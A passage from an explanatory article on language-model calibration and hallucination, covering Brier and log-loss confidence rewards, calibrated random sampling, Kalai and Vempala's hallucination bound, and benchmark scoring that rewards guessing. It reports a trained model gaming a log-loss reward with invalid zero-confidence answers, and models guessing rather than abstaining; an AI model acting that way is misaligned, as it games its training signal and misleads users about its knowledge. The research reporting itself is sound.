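They also tested the repair in a system that answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only when the model's confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. After training on log loss, the same change increased the share from under 2% to 84%. Looking up documents for 58% of the questions then gave 95% of the accuracy gain from doing so for all of them.

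All of these results are for the kinds of question used in training. Kadavath and colleagues had found that such skills transfer imperfectly to other kinds. They trained a base model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. When they trained it only on trivia, its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia but often poor on arithmetic, code and story completion, where it was mostly underconfident.

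Post-training also doesn't damage every measure of confidence equally. Of the five open models that Xie and colleagues tested as released, four had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.25 on multiple-choice questions. The fifth, GLM-4 9B, had an error of only 0.04 on those questions but 0.21 on the Yes/No check, so a developer who looked only at its multiple-choice results would have missed the problem.

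### Rewards that include a proper score

Another option is to keep the reward but make honesty about confidence part of it. Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule like log loss. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

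Log loss fails as the penalty here. If the model states its true chance p of being correct, its average reward is p minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is often negative.

| Chance that the answer is right | Best average reward, Brier score | Best average reward, log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
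| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under log loss, a model whose best answer has less than a 65% chance of being right scores better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues observed this on a small artificial task. The model trained with the log penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence to nearly every question, and had a calibration error of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. The model trained with the Brier score had a calibration error of 0.02 and an accuracy of 34.4%. In pretraining, a model can't lower its log loss this way because the dataset determines the text it is scored on.

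The Brier reward has also worked on real problems. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small open models on mathematics with several rewards. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while two rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. The pattern was similar across datasets and models, except in one case where a model often failed to write its answer in the required format.

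*CALIBER* (2026) extends the idea to confidence stated before the model starts reasoning, which could help a system decide whether a question is worth a long attempt. It trains this early estimate to match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the estimate after reasoning to match whether that particular attempt was right. Training both from the start made the early estimates collapse to a handful of values, because the success of single attempts varies much more than the share and left the early estimates with only a weak training signal. Training the early estimates first, then adding the other rewards, avoided this.

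It is hard to know how widely the leading companies have adopted such repairs. The newer experiments described here used open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, partly because many of the measurements require token probabilities or a base model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training will keep harming calibration as long as developers select models for accuracy and generally don't measure calibration.

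### Sampling from a requested distribution

When someone asks a model for random output, such as a number drawn from a stated distribution, calibration instead means that the outputs have the requested frequencies. Low log loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee this, because the source of that text may not follow such requests either. People asked for a random number from 1 to 10 tend to pick 7 too often, and a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same.

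*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of training models to sample correctly from a given distribution, using 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt named one of 24 families of distributions, gave the distribution's parameters, and asked for a single number.

The first calculates the right probability for every next token. Suppose a user asks the model to roll a fair twelve-sided die, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 4/12, because 1, 10, 11 and 12 all start with it. After that 1, the number should either end or continue with 0, 1 or 2, each of the four with probability 1/4. Training minimises the KL divergence from these targets to the model's probabilities.

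The second method draws numbers from the requested distribution and trains on them with ordinary log loss. Each example contains only one number, so this took about ten times as many training steps, but the results were similar. Training with log loss therefore produces calibrated sampling when the training text has the right frequencies.

The researchers tested the models on 12 families of distributions that were not in the training data, including one with four separate peaks. They measured the average distance the sampled values would have to move to match the requested distribution, relative to that distribution's width. Both methods typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four. Across four rewordings of the prompt, the fine-tuned models' worst result was better than the original model's best.

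Some of the improvement carried over to requests without numbers, such as naming a random city or animal. The number of different first tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability grew by a factor of 10 to 100. Calibration is harder to judge for these requests, because "a random city" doesn't specify whether a village should be as likely as Tokyo. The training also made some models worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic reasoning.

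## Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

Suppose a model has no information about anyone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It is perfectly calibrated, because any given date is right for about one person in 365. But if it answers by sampling a date, the answer is wrong 99.7% of the time. Calibration requires only that probabilities match frequencies, so a calibrated model can still give an answer when all its probabilities are low.

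In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Good prediction itself leads a model to state some falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many such posts, so a good predictor has to give them some probability. When a model makes up such a post, the post is almost certainly false.

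### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

The theorem sets a minimum rate at which calibrated models generate false factoids. A factoid is a plausible piece of information that may be true or false. The training data are n documents drawn independently from the source. Each document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training data is true. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n.

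The theorem assumes that false factoids far outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true. Claims about who ate what for lunch roughly fit these assumptions, but claims about arithmetic don't.

To define calibration, Kalai and Vempala group together factoids to which the model gives about the same probability. The model is calibrated if its probability for the factoids in each group equals their average probability under the source. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and this averaged source. With probability at least 99%,

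rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n.

The monofact rate is close to the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next fact from the source is missing from the training data. A calibrated model must assign about that much total probability to unseen factoids. Nearly all of these factoids are false, and the model can't separate them from the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

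The bound can't be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that picks a random unseen factoid at the monofact rate and otherwise repeats a fact from the training data. Its rate of false statements is at most the monofact rate.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantee that a model with a small D rarely generates text that the source never generates. If the source never states falsehoods and the model states them 20% of the time, D is at least −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. So a calibrated model can't have a very small D if the monofact rate is high.

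### When 20% of birthdays appear once

Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". Each person has one correct birthday, and the source either gives it or says it doesn't know. The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday the training data give exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With 364 wrong dates per person, the error rate is, with probability at least 99%, at least

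singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ is a measure of miscalibration.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them each give the birthday of a person whose birthday appears in no other example. The singleton rate is 20%. The next two terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 18.0% of its answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient, calibrated method can keep the error rate to at most 20.1%. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the two terms subtract more in total, and the lower bound falls to 7.7%.

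The 20% is a share of examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples covered 5 million well-known people, 80% of the people in the data would appear only once. The theorem assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training data. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see far more errors.

### From generating statements to classifying them

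Kalai and colleagues derive this result from a more general one, which compares generating valid statements with recognising them. In their classification task, half the examples are valid statements from the source and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the classifier. If there are E possible errors, it labels a statement valid when its probability is above 1/E. With V possible valid statements,

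error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to all statements above the threshold.

The proof splits twice the misclassification rate into two parts. The first is the share of possible errors to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold, 1/E. The model generates these errors at a rate at least equal to that share. The second part is how often the source produces a valid statement below the threshold. The model's total probability below the threshold is at most δ smaller than this rate. Valid statements account for at most V/E of that total, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

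For the unknown birthday, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including all the valid statements, and misclassifies 50% of the examples. With δ equal to zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

The bound also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so after "completely out of" it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If each is right half the time, the model makes an error at least half the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the one D. A better model can remove errors like these, but it can't infer a birthday that wasn't in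 its training data.

The result doesn't work in reverse. A model that repeats one particular falsehood 30% of the time can classify almost every statement correctly.

### Which kind of calibration the argument needs

Kalai and Vempala's theorem requires calibration at every probability level, measured over whole pieces of information regardless of how the model words them. The 2025 result requires only that δ is small at one threshold, which is a much weaker condition. Nakkiran and colleagues measured answer-level calibration, which differs from both. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4's good calibration on multiple-choice questions before post-training, but this is only indirect evidence about the statements a model generates.

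Their argument from log loss is more direct, and it resembles the one for answer-level calibration. If δ is not zero, we can lower the loss by multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by some factor, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to one. Without prompts, the best factor lowers the loss by at least 2δ² nats per statement, or 0.02 nats when δ is 0.1. But as with trivia questions, training might not remove this excess loss if few texts are about birthdays.

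Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on bigram models, which predict each item from the one before and are small enough to control fully. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The false-statement rate stayed below the monofact rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

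They also deliberately made models worse calibrated. They fine-tuned a small transformer, T5-Small, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This reduced hallucinations by about 40%, but accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10%.

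### Facts seen many times

The theorem gives no minimum error rate for facts that appear at least twice in the training data. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on these facts, or on systematic facts such as 17 < 252,395. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many facts.

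Court citations probably belong here too, since later cases and commentary often repeat them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Some of the models may not have been trained on the right case, but that is unlikely to be the main cause of the fabrications.

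As with rare tokens, more data may not greatly reduce the share of facts that appear only once. Developers also remove duplicates from their training data, which can leave a repeated fact with only one appearance.

### Abstaining and looking facts up

Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never states a falsehood. But it is badly calibrated to a source in which people state facts.

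Log loss penalises a model for saying "I don't know" when the source would give an answer. Suppose the source always gives a date when stating a birthday, while a model that doesn't know the birthday says "I don't know" 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over the dates. Its loss on each such birthday is 2.3 nats higher than if it had spread all its probability evenly over the dates. Unless the source often abstains, developers have to teach abstention after pretraining.

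Looking facts up also helps. If a search finds the birthday, the model only has to copy it, regardless of how often it appeared in the training data. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors when a program can check the answer against a document. They suggest consulting a database even if it contains only facts from the training data. However, when a search finds nothing, the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining. Searching also doesn't help a model that miscounts letters.

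### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets an eighth of them right. The guesser scores 65% and ranks higher, although 35% of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

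"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to existing tests that the model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The table gives the average score for answering. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
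| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above the threshold. Unlike the Brier reward, this scheme doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. *I-CALM* (2026) applies a similar idea to models already in use, with a prompt that states the scores for answering and abstaining.

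Ordinary scoring certainly rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue in 2025, and again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), that benchmarks are the main reason hallucinations persist, but this is less certain. The survey of benchmarks shows what developers have an incentive to do, but not how much that incentive changes their models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also encourages guessing, and would do so even without public leaderboards.

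### Unseen statements that are true

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under this assumption, giving up calibration does not prevent falsehoods. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, then with probability at least 99%, the rate of false statements is at least 99.99% of the innovation rate. A model can therefore avoid falsehoods only by never saying anything new. This may be why repeating examples helped in some of Miao and Kearns' experiments, since repetition shifts probability towards statements the model has already seen.

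Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that the same assumption makes discovery practically impossible for any learning method. In science, existing data make some new statements much more plausible than others, and the paper calls these plausible candidates the frontier. If each candidate has a 10% to 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on them makes, on average, one to nine false statements for every discovery.

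They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields and in both families of open models they tested. Monofacts, which the theorem links to falsehoods, therefore also seem to help models make discoveries.

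Mathematics is a clearer exception. A new theorem follows from known rules, so it is a systematic fact and the lower bound doesn't apply. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that, while they were working on their paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models answer factual questions wrongly instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The hallucination rate is presumably a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only 6%. The website also lists hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude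 Opus 4.7.

By November 2026, the lowest rate was much lower. Voss reports 4.2% for Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1 of the benchmark, the best result among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If this rate is defined the same way as the earlier one, the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. The figures may come from different versions of the benchmark, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. But they suggest that a model can answer many questions and still abstain on most of those it would get wrong. The underlying base model may state falsehoods as often as the theorem predicts, because post-training alone can teach a model to abstain.
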